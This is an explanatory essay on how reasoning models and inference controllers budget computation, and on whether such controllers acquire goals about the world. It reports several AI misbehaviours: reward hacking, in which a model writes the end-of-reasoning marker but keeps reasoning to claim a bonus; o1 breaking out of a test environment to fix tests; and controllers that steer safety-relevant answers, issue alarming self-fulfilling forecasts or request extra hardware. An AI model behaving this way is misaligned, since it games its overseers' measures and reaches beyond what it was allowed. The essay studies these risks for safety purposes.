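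Length penalties may not necessarily reduce accuracy. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) used the simplest penalty available, which cuts off any answer that exceeds a limit, and improved other parts of the reinforcement learning. Answers became over 70 per cent shorter, and accuracy was higher than that of all earlier methods in the comparison. NVIDIA attributes earlier accuracy losses to poor optimization rather than to simple penalties. When a length penalty fails, the cause may therefore lie more in the particular training recipe than in learned budgets in general.

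### Choosing whether to reason at all

Many questions need no written reasoning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, found that a 7-billion-parameter model did about as well without it on the three easier levels of a five-level math test, and slightly better on the easiest. They trained the model to choose between reasoning and answering at once by maximizing

$$\mathbb{1}[\text{no reasoning}] \times \delta + \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \text{original model's accuracy on the question}$$

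The model earns a bonus of δ for answering directly, so training favours a direct answer only when it reduces accuracy by less than δ. If δ is 0.05, the model should answer directly when direct answers would be right 92 per cent of the time and reasoned answers 95 per cent. It should reason when the figures are 60 and 80 per cent. The bonus is the same whether a direct answer saves 200 tokens or 10,000.

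The original model always reasoned before answering, so it produced no direct answers to learn from. Zhang and colleagues solved this by making the model skip the reasoning in half of its training attempts. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this shortened answers by 53 per cent and raised average accuracy on three math tests by 2.4 points. Always skipping the reasoning would have lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, so the gain depended on choosing when to skip.

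A bonus for answering without reasoning depends on how the training program detects reasoning. A method called AutoThink counted an answer as direct if it began with the marker that ends reasoning. In *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a model from AutoThink's first training stage and found that it would write the marker, reason at length anyway, and receive the higher reward. On the 2024 AIME, the answers counted as direct averaged 10,845 tokens, only 9 per cent fewer than the 11,976 for answers with open reasoning.

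This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the reward without doing what its developers wanted. It does not require an intention to deceive. Answers with reasoning after the marker were correct more often and still earned the bonus, so ordinary training made them more common. The case shows that training fits a learned reasoning budget to whatever the reward measures, but not that the network represented the reward or planned to get it.

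One remedy is to limit the length of direct answers, but a single limit works poorly because a direct solution to a hard problem can be longer than full reasoning on an easy one. Gan and colleagues instead set a separate limit for each question, equal to twice the average length of the written solutions at the end of reasoned responses. Reasoned answers earn 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Direct answers within the limit earn 2 if correct and −1 if wrong, and those beyond it earn −2.

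With this reward, models used about half as many tokens as the originals and were more accurate. Fewer than 10 per cent of the answers classed as direct still contained hidden reasoning. But the reward strongly favours direct answers. A direct answer that is right with probability *p* earns 3*p* − 1 on average. If reasoning succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a direct answer earns more whenever its chance of being right is above 63 per cent. In principle, the model could give up as much as 27 percentage points of accuracy to skip the reasoning.

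Counting tokens can also miss work that produces no text, such as the extra passes of a looped model. A penalty on tokens alone would not apply to those passes, so training could move computation into them.

### Overthinking and underthinking in current models

The largest savings described so far come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, mostly on math problems with checkable answers. Larger models have similar inefficiencies. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim et al., 2025) tested 33 models on simple questions from 72 domains and on hard reasoning tasks, and none did well on both. Reasoning models often wrote hundreds of unnecessary tokens on the simplest questions, while models without reasoning did too little reasoning on the hard tasks.

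*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) still found substantial overthinking in all six reasoning models it tested on math, science and programming. The amount varied even among 16 attempts by the same model at the same question. Wasted reasoning therefore depends partly on the path an attempt takes, which a controller given only the question could not predict.

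Reasoning for longer does not always correct a bad start. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) cites a finding that models lose nearly 20 per cent in accuracy when they begin with a poor approach, because later checking seldom corrects it. Such a model may write at length and still consider too few alternatives, so length alone is an unreliable measure of underthinking.

Long reasoning still improves the accuracy of current models. *Exstill* (2026) gives DeepSeek's figures for its V4.1-Flash model, which lets users set its reasoning effort. Raising the setting from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight tests from 67.1 to 76.3 per cent and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. Cutting this model's reasoning by more than half would therefore clearly reduce its accuracy, unlike the cuts that Zhang and colleagues made in their small models.

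Companies now commonly combine such effort settings with a reasoning budget that the model adjusts itself. According to *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), Anthropic recommends adaptive reasoning at low, medium or high effort instead of a fixed token budget. Researchers are also training smaller models to adjust their own reasoning. *When2Think* (2026) trains a model to choose whether to reason and how much. When this model answers correctly without reasoning, its answers are mostly short, unlike those of AutoThink.

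The best evidence on how well frontier models allocate their reasoning comes from *TuringSpace* (2026), which tested ten models on 125 interactive visual puzzles. Raising the effort setting helped only some models, and total reasoning did not distinguish strong models from weak ones. Strong models wrote much more on the hardest quarter of the puzzles than on the easiest quarter, while weak models wrote almost the same amount on both. Training with a length penalty could produce this pattern, but so could skill at the puzzles, because a capable model may finish the easy ones sooner.

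## Learned habit and run-time calculation in compute budgeting

A model that writes more on hard puzzles may have learned how much text each kind of puzzle usually needs. This is amortized metareasoning, a trained mapping from an input or internal state to a compute choice. It works like a habit because the model doesn't estimate value at run time. Alternatively, the model may estimate, as it works, how much another step would improve its answer. This is explicit metareasoning, in which a system estimates the value of candidate computations at run time.

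A habit and a calculation can produce identical behaviour. With a penalty of 0.002 per sample, the program that estimates a probability by sampling explanations stops after five samples if they all agree and after nine if they split as evenly as possible. One version could calculate the value of each sample and compare it with the penalty. Another could look up its results so far in a table that marks each of the 39 possible combinations "stop" or "continue". Both versions take the same samples on every query, but the table doesn't contain the value of a sample or the penalty.

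Training can produce either a learned habit or a run-time calculation, because the reward depends on the answer and the number of samples, not on how the network decides when to stop. If the penalty per sample never changes and there are few kinds of query, a table of when to stop is short and easy to learn. If training covers thousands of combinations of penalty and difficulty, learning to calculate may be a more compact way to fit them all. A network could also combine the two, for example by storing a rough value for each kind of input and comparing it with a penalty given in the prompt.

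The calculating version is closer to a utility-guided controller because it represents the benefit of more computation and the resources it would use, then chooses the best balance between them. It can therefore adapt to situations that training never covered. A habit's behaviour in a new situation depends on which familiar situation the new one resembles.

### Bayesian metalevel policy search

Bayesian metalevel policy search, the method introduced in *Learning to select computations*, is partly learned and partly calculated. It relies on upper and lower limits for the benefit of a computation, including whatever later computations it makes possible. If more computation never makes decisions worse on average, this benefit is at least the benefit of deciding immediately afterwards (the one-step value of information, VOI₁). It is at most the benefit of knowing the unknown quantities exactly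 (the value of perfect information, VPI). The method estimates the value of a computation *c* in belief state *b* as a weighted mixture:

$$\widehat{\text{VOC}}(c,b) = w_1\,\text{VOI}_1(c,b) + w_2\,\text{VPI}(b) + w_3\,\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}}(c,b) - w_4\,\text{cost}(c)$$

VPI_sub is the value of perfect information about only the quantities relevant to *c*, such as the danger to one city in the tornado example. The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, and can be higher because the first computation in a series may be useful only if the program also spends compute on the rest.

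In the earlier true-or-false example, where each sample reduces the reward by 0.02 and the first came out "true", VOI₁ for a second sample is zero. Knowing exactly how often samples come out "true" would raise the expected reward from 0.333 to 0.5, so VPI is 0.167. If training has set *w*₁ and *w*₂ to 0.5 and *w*₄ to 2, the estimated value of the second sample is 0.5 × 0.167 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.043, and the program takes it. The Bellman equation gave a plan for this case that was worth 0.04 more than stopping.

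The program calculates the benefits at run time, but training sets the weights. Training tests each set of weights on many simulated problems, measures the average reward, and uses the results to pick the next set. With only three free weights, this search usually found a nearly optimal policy in fewer than ten rounds.

*Learning to select computations* tested the method on three problems. On the first, the true-or-false problem with up to 29 samples, the method came within 5.2 per cent of the best possible performance at every penalty per sample. It beat the one-step rule by 7 to 36 per cent wherever the best policy took more than one sample.

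In the second problem, the program chose between two to five options with unknown success rates, and could simulate any of them first. In the third, it planned a route through a branching tree in which every position hid a reward of 1 or −1, and it could pay to reveal rewards before setting out. The table shows average rewards after subtracting the price of computing, with the planning rewards divided by the height of the tree:

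| Method | Choosing an option | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 0.660 | Not calculated for large trees |
| Blinkered policy | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Bayesian metalevel policy search | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| One-step rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.58 | Not tested |
| Always computing as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The deep Q-network is the closest thing to a habit in this comparison. It learns from experience what total reward to expect from each choice in each belief state, without working out what a simulation might reveal. It trained on more than five times as many problems as the policy search, but did worse than the one-step rule, which needs no training. The policy search had much less to learn because it calculated the benefits. The comparison used a single standard network on a toy problem, so it does not show that habits are generally worse.

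The weights are a kind of habit, because the best weights depend on the penalty for computing. On the true-or-false problem with a penalty of 0.001, the formula fitted the exact values best with weights of 0.76 on VPI, 0.46 on VOI₁ and 4.5 on the penalty. (This fit did not require the weights to add up to 1.) With a penalty of 0.1, the best fit was the one-step rule. A program with fixed weights would still respond to a sudden increase in the penalty, because the penalty is in the formula, but its weights would be out of date.

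### The time spent on deciding

Calculating the value of a computation takes time that the program could have spent on the problem. *Learning to select computations* measured this overhead in the tornado example, in which the manager has 24 hours to decide about 10 or 30 cities. Choosing the next weather simulation took one to three milliseconds, while each simulation took at least 15 minutes. Even if each choice were allowed 3.6 seconds, the manager would lose at most one simulation, and the decisions were still better than when simulations were spread evenly over the cities. The overhead would matter far more if each simulation also took only a few milliseconds.

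Deciding how long to spend on metareasoning takes time too, which leads to the endless regress that Lin and colleagues described. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, stopped the regress after one extra level by dividing the total time into three parts:

$$t = t_e + t_m + t_{mm}$$

Here *t*ₑ is the time spent solving the problem, *t*ₘ is the time spent planning how to solve it, and *t*ₘₘ is the time spent working out the best split between the two. The program calculates the best split by inserting a few numbers into formulas derived in advance, so *t*ₘₘ is small and constant.

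In their simplest model, the program does no planning and only decides when to stop. The value of its answer after *t* seconds is 1 − *e*^(−*kt*), and each second of delay subtracts *c* from that value. The best time to stop is ln(*k*/*c*)/*k*. With *k* at 0.1 and *c* at 0.04, the program should work for 9.16 seconds. Doubling *c* to 0.08 cuts this to 2.23 seconds.

Planning can increase the rate *k* at which the answer improves. Suppose the program must reach 95 per cent of the full value, which takes 30 seconds at a rate of 0.1. If each second of planning adds 0.1 to the rate, the quickest approach is to plan for about 4.5 seconds and solve for about 5.5, a total of about 10 seconds. But if the rate is 1 from the start, solving takes only 3 seconds and any planning makes the total longer.

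Horvitz and Breese calculate the long-run value of planning as the average gain per problem times the number of problems the program will handle. They also note that a program can apply a stored solution instead of working out how to split its time on each problem. Their paper does not compare calculation with trained habits, but the same accounting applies. Suppose calculating a good budget takes one second per query, and learning a habit that gives equally good budgets for one kind of query takes 1,000 seconds of training. The habit saves time overall once there are more than 1,000 queries of that kind. If there are only ten, calculating their budgets takes ten seconds in total, and one second per query is negligible if each query could use an hour of computing.

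Efficiency therefore favours habits for frequent inputs and calculation for rare inputs that need a lot of computation. However, training encourages this division only if its penalty covers the controller's own computation. An ordinary language model does about the same amount of work per token whether or not part of that work estimates the value of continuing, so a penalty on tokens does not discourage a calculation that fits within this work.

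### Changing the price of a sample

The two versions of the sampling program can respond differently when the penalty per sample changes. If it rises from 0.002 to 0.008, the calculating version stops after two samples if they agree and after three if they do not, because the next sample would reduce the expected squared error by only 0.0075 or 0.0067, respectively. The table still requires between five and nine samples. The expected squared error plus the sampling penalty is 0.074 for the table and 0.057 for the calculating version.

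A network could pass this test without calculating anything. If training included both penalties per sample and the prompt stated which one applied, the network could have learned a separate table for each. The test is therefore more informative with a penalty that training never included. At a penalty of 0.03, for example, the version that calculates takes no samples, because even the first is worth only 0.028. But a learned habit that varies smoothly with the penalty might also lead the network to take none.

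A better test changes the benefit of sampling along with the penalty for each sample. If the sampling penalty is 0.008 and errors also count four times as much, the calculating version goes back to five and nine samples, because only the ratio of benefit to penalty matters. A habit that depends on the sampling penalty alone would still stop after two or three.

A network that calculates at run time can also fail the price test. In many training methods, the price appears in the reward but not in the network's input. A network trained this way might estimate the benefit of each step at run time and compare it with a threshold fixed during training. It would then respond to a change in how useful each step is, but not to a new price.

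### Evidence from trained networks

Few experiments on trained networks come close to these tests, and none settles which kind of controller a network contains. The closest is *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026), which had an 8-billion-parameter language model answer questions about data files whose format was hidden. The model could check one feature of the format at a time, such as which character separated the columns, or guess the format and run its code. Every check or run reduced the final reward by a stated fraction. The model was trained with reinforcement learning on four ratios of the run penalty to the check penalty.

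The trained model tested the format before its first run in every case at all four price ratios. It had learned one routine, although the prompt gave the prices and training had varied them. Ding and colleagues then added each format's probability to the prompt, using estimates that a small separate network made from the file's name. A model trained with these probabilities adjusted to the prices, and its average reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 without them.

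They also gave the untrained model a puzzle with a prize in one of three boxes, where checking a box reduced the prize's value. When the prompt stated the probabilities and the model could reason in writing, it followed the best policy 94 per cent of the time. Without written reasoning, it did so only 20 per cent of the time. A language model can therefore follow a habit on one task and calculate on another, and here the calculation depended on having the probabilities and being able to reason in writing.

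Written reasoning about compute use does not always determine the choice, though. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that a simple formula applied to a model's internal state could predict, before the model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. Altering that state could change the decision and usually made the reasoning longer. Some written reasoning may therefore justify a choice the model has already made.

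Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, argue for learned habit using tests of the effort setting in two of OpenAI's open models. Changing the setting hardly affected the length of reasoning on arithmetic and had only modest effects on other tasks. At every setting, the models wrote more on problems that take people longer. Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how the models divide their reasoning among problems. The test is weak, however, because the effort setting doesn't put a penalty on additional reasoning and barely changes how much the models do.

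The effort setting matters much more in the agents that *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) examined. They used far more tokens at higher effort, even on tasks that the same model had solved at lower effort. This looks like a habit of writing more whenever the setting is high, but a calculating controller might do the same if it treated high effort as a smaller penalty per token. The sampling program also takes more samples when the penalty per sample is smaller, even if all the samples agree.

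In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a network to write out the steps of a standard search algorithm on 500,000 mazes. On new mazes of the same type, the length of its output roughly matched the number of steps the algorithm needed. On a different type of maze, the match disappeared. On grids with no walls, the network solved only 5 out of 100 and sometimes wrote until it ran out of space. This is what we would expect from a learned habit, but the network was trained only to imitate the algorithm and was never rewarded for saving computation.

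*Just Enough Thinking* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about models that did learn to save computation. It adjusted the length penalty according to how often the model solved each question. The savings carried over from standard to competition problems, which the paper takes as evidence of calibration to difficulty rather than memorized patterns. However, a habit based on general signs of difficulty could carry over in the same way.

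Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also looked for budgets inside networks in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*. They used a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state, to predict how long its reasoning would be. Predictions made before the first word of reasoning correlated with the actual length at over 0.8. They also found that the internal state shifted in nearly the same direction for all harder questions, and further for the hardest. Pushing the state in this direction made the reasoning longer by making the marker that ends it less likely.

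A budget that can be predicted from the question alone is consistent with a habit, but the budget can also change during the answer. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) used probes on models' internal states to estimate how many tokens remained in an answer. In 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, reading the state throughout the answer worked better than making one estimate at the start and counting down. In one model, the estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", though the probe may have been responding only to that word. In another model, pushing the state along the probe's direction changed the average answer length from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283. Merzouk and colleagues caution that this does not show that the model normally uses the estimate.

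Even if the model uses its estimate of remaining length, it could expect to write 200 more tokens because similar answers usually took that long, without representing how much those tokens would improve the answer. To find a controller that calculates whether to continue, researchers would need to locate separate internal signals for the expected improvement and the computation required. They could then change one signal at a time and check whether the model stops when the improvement is too small to justify the computation.

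## Whether a controller of inference has a goal about the world

A controller could calculate the value of every computation it runs without having a world-directed goal, meaning a preference about the world outside the computation. For the Montreal query, it would weigh the likely change in the estimate against the time used, and it would make the same choices whether rain was welcome or disastrous. A controller that scored better when its forecasts changed people's behaviour would have such a goal. Both controllers might count as agents, but only a world-directed goal gives a system a reason to influence people.

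### The tool AI debate

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building advanced AI as a tool instead of an agent. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. In Karnofsky's view, a tool is safer because a person decides what to do with its output.

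A controller of inference resembles both a tool and an agent. It shows its user only an answer, but it runs the computations it selects without anyone's approval. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, points out that most software already acts without approval, as when a computer reallocates its memory. A program can therefore be a tool for its user while acting as an agent over its own computations.

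In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that this inner agency tends to extend beyond the network's own computation. A network gets more accuracy from the same amount of computation if it can choose which parts of an input to examine and how long to work on them, as Graves's halting network and PonderNet do. Choosing well is a decision problem, and the learning methods that solve it also teach systems to act. Gwern also sees "no hard Cartesian boundary between an algorithm & its environment", so the network would likewise benefit from choosing what to fetch from a database, which images to request for training and which experiments to run. Each extension improves its answers, so competition favours systems that control more.

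Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as accurate as the best tool. An agent can always behave like a tool by taking no action except answering. He notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also covers only accuracy. A system can learn to control its computation without having any goal about the world, as Guez and colleagues' Sokoban network did from prediction loss alone.

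The argument therefore depends mostly on the lack of a boundary between internal operations and actions in the world. Gwern is right that a continuum runs from attention to web search, but a designer decides how far along it a network's options extend. A Montreal program without a search tool cannot simply give itself one. This limit reduces accuracy and speed, and Gwern doubts that many designers will keep accepting the loss. For example, if a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, even a much faster program can't make them more than twice as fast while the supervisor stays.

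Two related arguments apply less directly to a predictor. *Tools want to become agents* observes that an AI tool asked for the best plan to achieve a goal may recommend using itself, since it is the most capable resource available. This argument applies to systems that rank plans, but the Montreal program only estimates probabilities. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AIs behave more like agents as training makes them more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix broken tests. Reasoning models such as o1 learn from rewards for solving problems, so the example is weak evidence about a network that learns only to predict.

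Yudkowsky's main objection concerns how a tool presents its results. If a chess computer's reason for a move is a search tree with billions of branches, nobody can read it, so the system has to select an explanation. A precise rule for selecting explanations needs a quantity to maximize, such as how closely the user's beliefs about the consequences match reality. But those beliefs, and what the user does because of them, are part of the world, so the system would be optimizing over the world.

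He illustrates this with a commenter's example. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that the patient will die soon and nothing can prevent it. The patient commits suicide in despair, which makes the forecast accurate. Judging the system by how good the outcome is, instead of by accuracy, causes a different problem, because a false forecast might then be the best way to bring about the outcome it rates highly.

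According to a comment in the discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"?*, a tool would optimize its answer separately from the presentation, so it would not choose a presentation that makes the answer come true. Scientist AI partly follows this approach, since it reports a number whose training target doesn't depend on the reader. But the choice of explanations can change that number, so a controller could influence a reader through the computations it chooses, even with no control over the wording.

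### An optimizer inside the network

In their 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described another way for a goal to appear. Training is a search for weights that give a low loss. On some tasks, that search may find a network that itself searches among options and ranks them by an objective represented inside it. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its objective can differ from the training loss because training only tests how the network behaves on the training data.

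A controller that calculates the value of each computation is a mesa-optimizer, unlike a stored table of stopping points. But the controller ranks computations, so being a mesa-optimizer does not by itself give it a goal about the world. Whether it has such a goal depends on which objective it acquired.

Suppose a developer rewards a controller for accuracy against known answers, and every computation available during training is sound. Greater certainty then goes with greater accuracy on average, so a controller that learned to maximize its own certainty would earn the same reward as one that learned to maximize accuracy. The difference would appear only after deployment, when some computation produced certainty without good reason. Similarly, training could leave a network with an objective about the world if pursuing that objective also lowered the training loss.

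The argument shows that this can happen, but not how often. The experiments have not yet settled whether any of the trained networks contains a calculating controller, let alone what such a controller maximizes.

### Preferences and coordination

LawZero argues the opposing case. It defines a goal as a preference between outcomes in the environment, which a classifier trained on log likelihood lacks. Fornasiere and colleagues compare a good predictor to the laws of physics, since gravity pulls an apple down in the same way no matter who is sleeping under the tree. They add that holding a goal requires choosing between it and plausible alternatives, such as its opposite.

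A compute penalty involves such a choice. A developer could double the penalty, or even reward the controller for running longer, and each change would produce a different controller. The penalty therefore creates a preference. A penalty on steps concerns only the computation, while one on electricity or the user's waiting time also concerns the environment to a small degree.

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk, treats agency as a quantity. A system is agentic to the extent that it achieves goals robustly, despite chance and opponents. In Go, about one move in 100 is good enough against a reasonable opponent, and a player needs about 100 such moves to win. A player who moved at random would make all of them with probability

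$$0.01^{100} = 10^{-200}$$

Bengio uses the logarithm of this probability as a score for agency. The score is about 664 bits here and zero for the laws of physics.

Bengio and colleagues use the same idea to recognize intention, which they identify by behaviour that reliably produces an outcome unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. In one example, the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might require it to misjudge 100 replies to each user, all in the dangerous direction. If one Predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this figure illustrative, and their safety theorem does not assume independence.

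They give the same reply to the worry about mesa-optimizers. They argue that only a tiny share of the networks with a given training loss would produce a dangerous pattern of errors, whether an inner optimizer or an accident caused it. If no training signal depends on the effects of deployed answers, training gives those networks no direct advantage. They concede that an inner optimizer could still give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety, and that their claim that such networks are rare is a conjecture, not yet established for specific scenarios.

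A controller makes independent errors less plausible, because every query passes through it and a single bias can push thousands of answers in the same direction. Suppose it stops computing as soon as the estimated risk falls below the level at which the system releases an answer. It would then be biased towards release on all 10,000 replies. A rule this simple could be far more common among trained networks than 10,000 separate errors that happen to favour release.

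The coordination measure also needs a stated outcome. Coin tosses would reproduce the sampling program's table of 39 stop-or-continue entries about once in 550 billion attempts, so the table scores 39 bits. All 39 bits concern when to stop sampling rather than the weather.

### Three utilities for the same controller

Whether a controller has a goal about the world depends on what its utility measures. Let *b* be its belief when it chooses a computation, *m*′ the estimate that it ends with and reports, and *y* a number that is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The true value is *y**. Three utilities that a controller might have correspond to minimizing these penalties, each with the same charge for computing added:

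$$\underbrace{m'(1-m')}_{\text{uncertainty}} \qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_b\big[(m'-y)^2\big]}_{\text{expected error}} \qquad \underbrace{(m'-y^*)^2}_{\text{real error}}$$

If the computations are sound, the beliefs are accurate and the report affects nothing, the three penalties are equal on average and lead to the same choices. Ordinary queries therefore cannot show which penalty a controller minimizes. The penalties differ when the controller can make its own beliefs inaccurate or alter the outcome.

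As in the earlier Montreal example, a controller that minimizes uncertainty would run a faulty computation that moved its estimate of the chance of rain from 0.05 to 0.0001 for no reason. The computation would raise the expected error, judged by the controller's earlier belief of 0.05, from 0.0475 to 0.0500. If the chance of rain really is 5 per cent, the real error would rise by the same amount on average. A controller that minimizes either kind of error would therefore avoid the computation.

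The expected error gives this protection only if it is calculated using the earlier belief. If it is calculated using the new belief, it is the same as the uncertainty penalty.

A forecast can also affect what it predicts, which Fornasiere and colleagues discuss as performative prediction. Suppose a system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes 0.2, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 20 per cent chance of failing. If it publishes 0.9, they withdraw their money and the chance rises to 90 per cent. The controller decides which explanations the network considers. The network would arrive at 0.9 if it considered the bank's bad loans, and at 0.2 if it considered the bank's government support.

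Each forecast would match the chance of failure it produces. But an outcome with a 90 per cent chance is easier to predict than one with a 20 per cent chance, so the average squared error is 0.09 for the higher forecast and 0.16 for the lower one. If nobody saw the forecast, the chance of failure would stay at 20 per cent, and a forecast of 0.9 would have an average squared error of 0.65.

The controller's choice also depends on whether its belief takes the effect of publishing into account:

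| What the controller minimizes | Runs the faulty computation? | Forecast if depositors react | Forecast if nobody sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected error, ignoring the effect of publishing | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected error, including the effect of publishing | No | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Real error | No | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The controller that minimizes uncertainty causes a bank run too, but only as a side effect of choosing the more certain number. It would choose 0.9 even if nobody would ever see it. A controller can therefore do serious harm without having any goal about the world.

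Under Fornasiere and colleagues' definition, minimizing the real error creates a preference about the environment, though not for bank failures as such. If publishing 0.1 would reduce the chance of failure to 10 per cent, that forecast would have the same error as 0.9, so the controller would be indifferent between a bank with a 10 per cent chance of failing and one with a 90 per cent chance. It would favour either over a bank with an even chance of failing, because it prefers a predictable environment.

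Bengio's measure does not distinguish between these cases. A random choice between the two sets of explanations would produce a forecast of 0.9 half the time, so choosing 0.9 once scores only one bit. A controller that chose 0.9 for 100 banks in the same position would score 100 bits, whether it was minimizing uncertainty or real error. The score measures how reliably the controller produces the alarming forecasts, but not whether it produces them because of their effect on depositors.

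### A causal test for agency

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. By this test, a rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is usually in the right-hand square, and ice on the floor sometimes makes the mouse slip in the wrong direction. The mouse is an agent because it would adapt if these conditions changed. If experimenters started putting the cheese mostly on the left, it would learn to go left, and if the ice made it slip the wrong way most of the time, it would learn to set off in the opposite direction from the cheese.

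If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got any cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice. Its goal is therefore to get the cheese, and its position is only a means to that goal.

In the bank example, the last two columns of the table differ only in the effect of publishing the forecast. A controller that minimizes the real error, or an expected error that includes the effect of publishing, chooses differently in the two cases, so it is an agent with respect to the bank. A controller that minimizes uncertainty makes the same choice in both, so it is like the rock with respect to the bank. It is still an agent with respect to its computations, because it would run fewer of them if each carried a larger penalty.

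A controller that minimizes the real error would stop adjusting to depositors if what happened to the bank no longer affected the error score. The bank run is therefore a means to the controller's goal, an accurate forecast. That goal is still about the world, because the controller can make a forecast more accurate by changing either the forecast or the world.

The test gives different results for a finished system and for the process that made it. A thermostat would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat a policy trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because its weights stop changing when training ends.

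By this standard, a learned habit of stopping after a certain number of samples is not an agent. The sampling program that calculates is an agent over its computations, because it takes fewer samples when it is told that the penalty has risen. But training can still give a habit a goal. If training scored published forecasts on whether real banks then failed, it could produce a habit of issuing forecasts that alarm depositors, even in a network that never represents depositors.

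A controller can still have a goal about the world when a predicted outcome replaces the real one. Kenton and colleagues consider a proposal to score a content recommender on the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of on real clicks, to remove its incentive to change the user's opinions. They show that whether this works depends on where the model comes from. If developers fit the model to records of how past users responded, a change in how people react to recommendations would alter the predicted clicks, and therefore what the recommender learns to show. The recommender would then be influencing its users in a goal-directed way. The same would apply to the bank forecast if its expected error were calculated from a model of how depositors react to forecasts.

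A goal can also be hard to see when a system has several parts. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues find that if the critic stays fixed, the actor does not respond to a change in how actions affect the world. The critic's only objective is to predict the reward accurately. Yet together they steer the world towards higher reward, because the critic learns new predictions and the actor follows them. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent does not show this combined effect.

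Fornasiere and colleagues mention actor-critic systems as an earlier example of the idea behind their design, in which one part generates explanations and another evaluates them. If the evaluating part learned from the results of its deployed forecasts, the two parts together could acquire a goal about the world that inspecting either part alone might not reveal.

The version that ignores the effect of publishing is the clearest example in the table of an agent over computations only. It avoids unfounded certainty, and it doesn't change its choice when depositors react differently. But its forecasts can be wrong when publishing them changes the outcome.

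A controller that minimizes uncertainty is an agent only over computations as long as it has no other options. Gwern's essay cites a warning from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that simplifying or controlling the world can make questions about it easier to answer. If the controller could run experiments or act on the bank directly, and observe the results before reporting, it might reduce its uncertainty that way. Fornasiere and colleagues want Scientist AI to have no drive to do this. When two theories fit all past observations equally well, it is meant to average their predictions without seeking an experiment to decide between them.

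Minimizing the real error gives a controller a goal about the world when its forecasts can influence the outcomes it is scored on. If a developer instead trains it on whether rain fell in Montreal on past dates, no forecast can change the outcome. The training scores would not depend on how people react to deployed forecasts, so training could not adapt the controller to those reactions.

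## How far the controller's objective could reach

Training on past dates stops a controller from improving its score by changing the outcome it predicts, but it could still improve its score by getting more computing power. The value-of-computation formula doesn't define what a computation is, so it applies the same scale to anything a program can do before answering, from drawing a sample to renting a data centre.

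### A larger set of actions

Suppose the sampling program begins a query with equal probability on every value of φ, so its expected squared error is 0.083. As before, each sample carries a penalty of 0.002, but the program now has three other options. It can load five samples that it saved earlier, fetch 20 similar cases from a database (each as informative as a sample), or request enough hardware to work out φ exactly. With invented penalties for these options, the formula ranks all four:

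| Option | Cut in expected squared error | Penalty | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch 20 cases from a database | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.066 |
| Load five saved samples | 0.060 | 0.001 | 0.059 |
| Request hardware and work out φ exactly | 0.083 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Draw one sample | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.026 |

The hardware ranks above a single sample because the one-step rule ignores any samples that could follow the first. Without the database or the saved samples, a program using this rule would request the hardware. A controller that compared complete plans would keep sampling, because the total of error and penalties averages 0.032 with ordinary sampling and 0.050 with the hardware. Looking only one step ahead can therefore lead a controller to request large resources.

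The designer decides which options the program has. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest that Scientist AI could spend different amounts of time on different queries, and that its training could favour short explanations that reduce uncertainty about the answer. This controller would also make a trade-off, in this case between reducing uncertainty and keeping explanations short, but it could choose only among explanations, so it could not request hardware.

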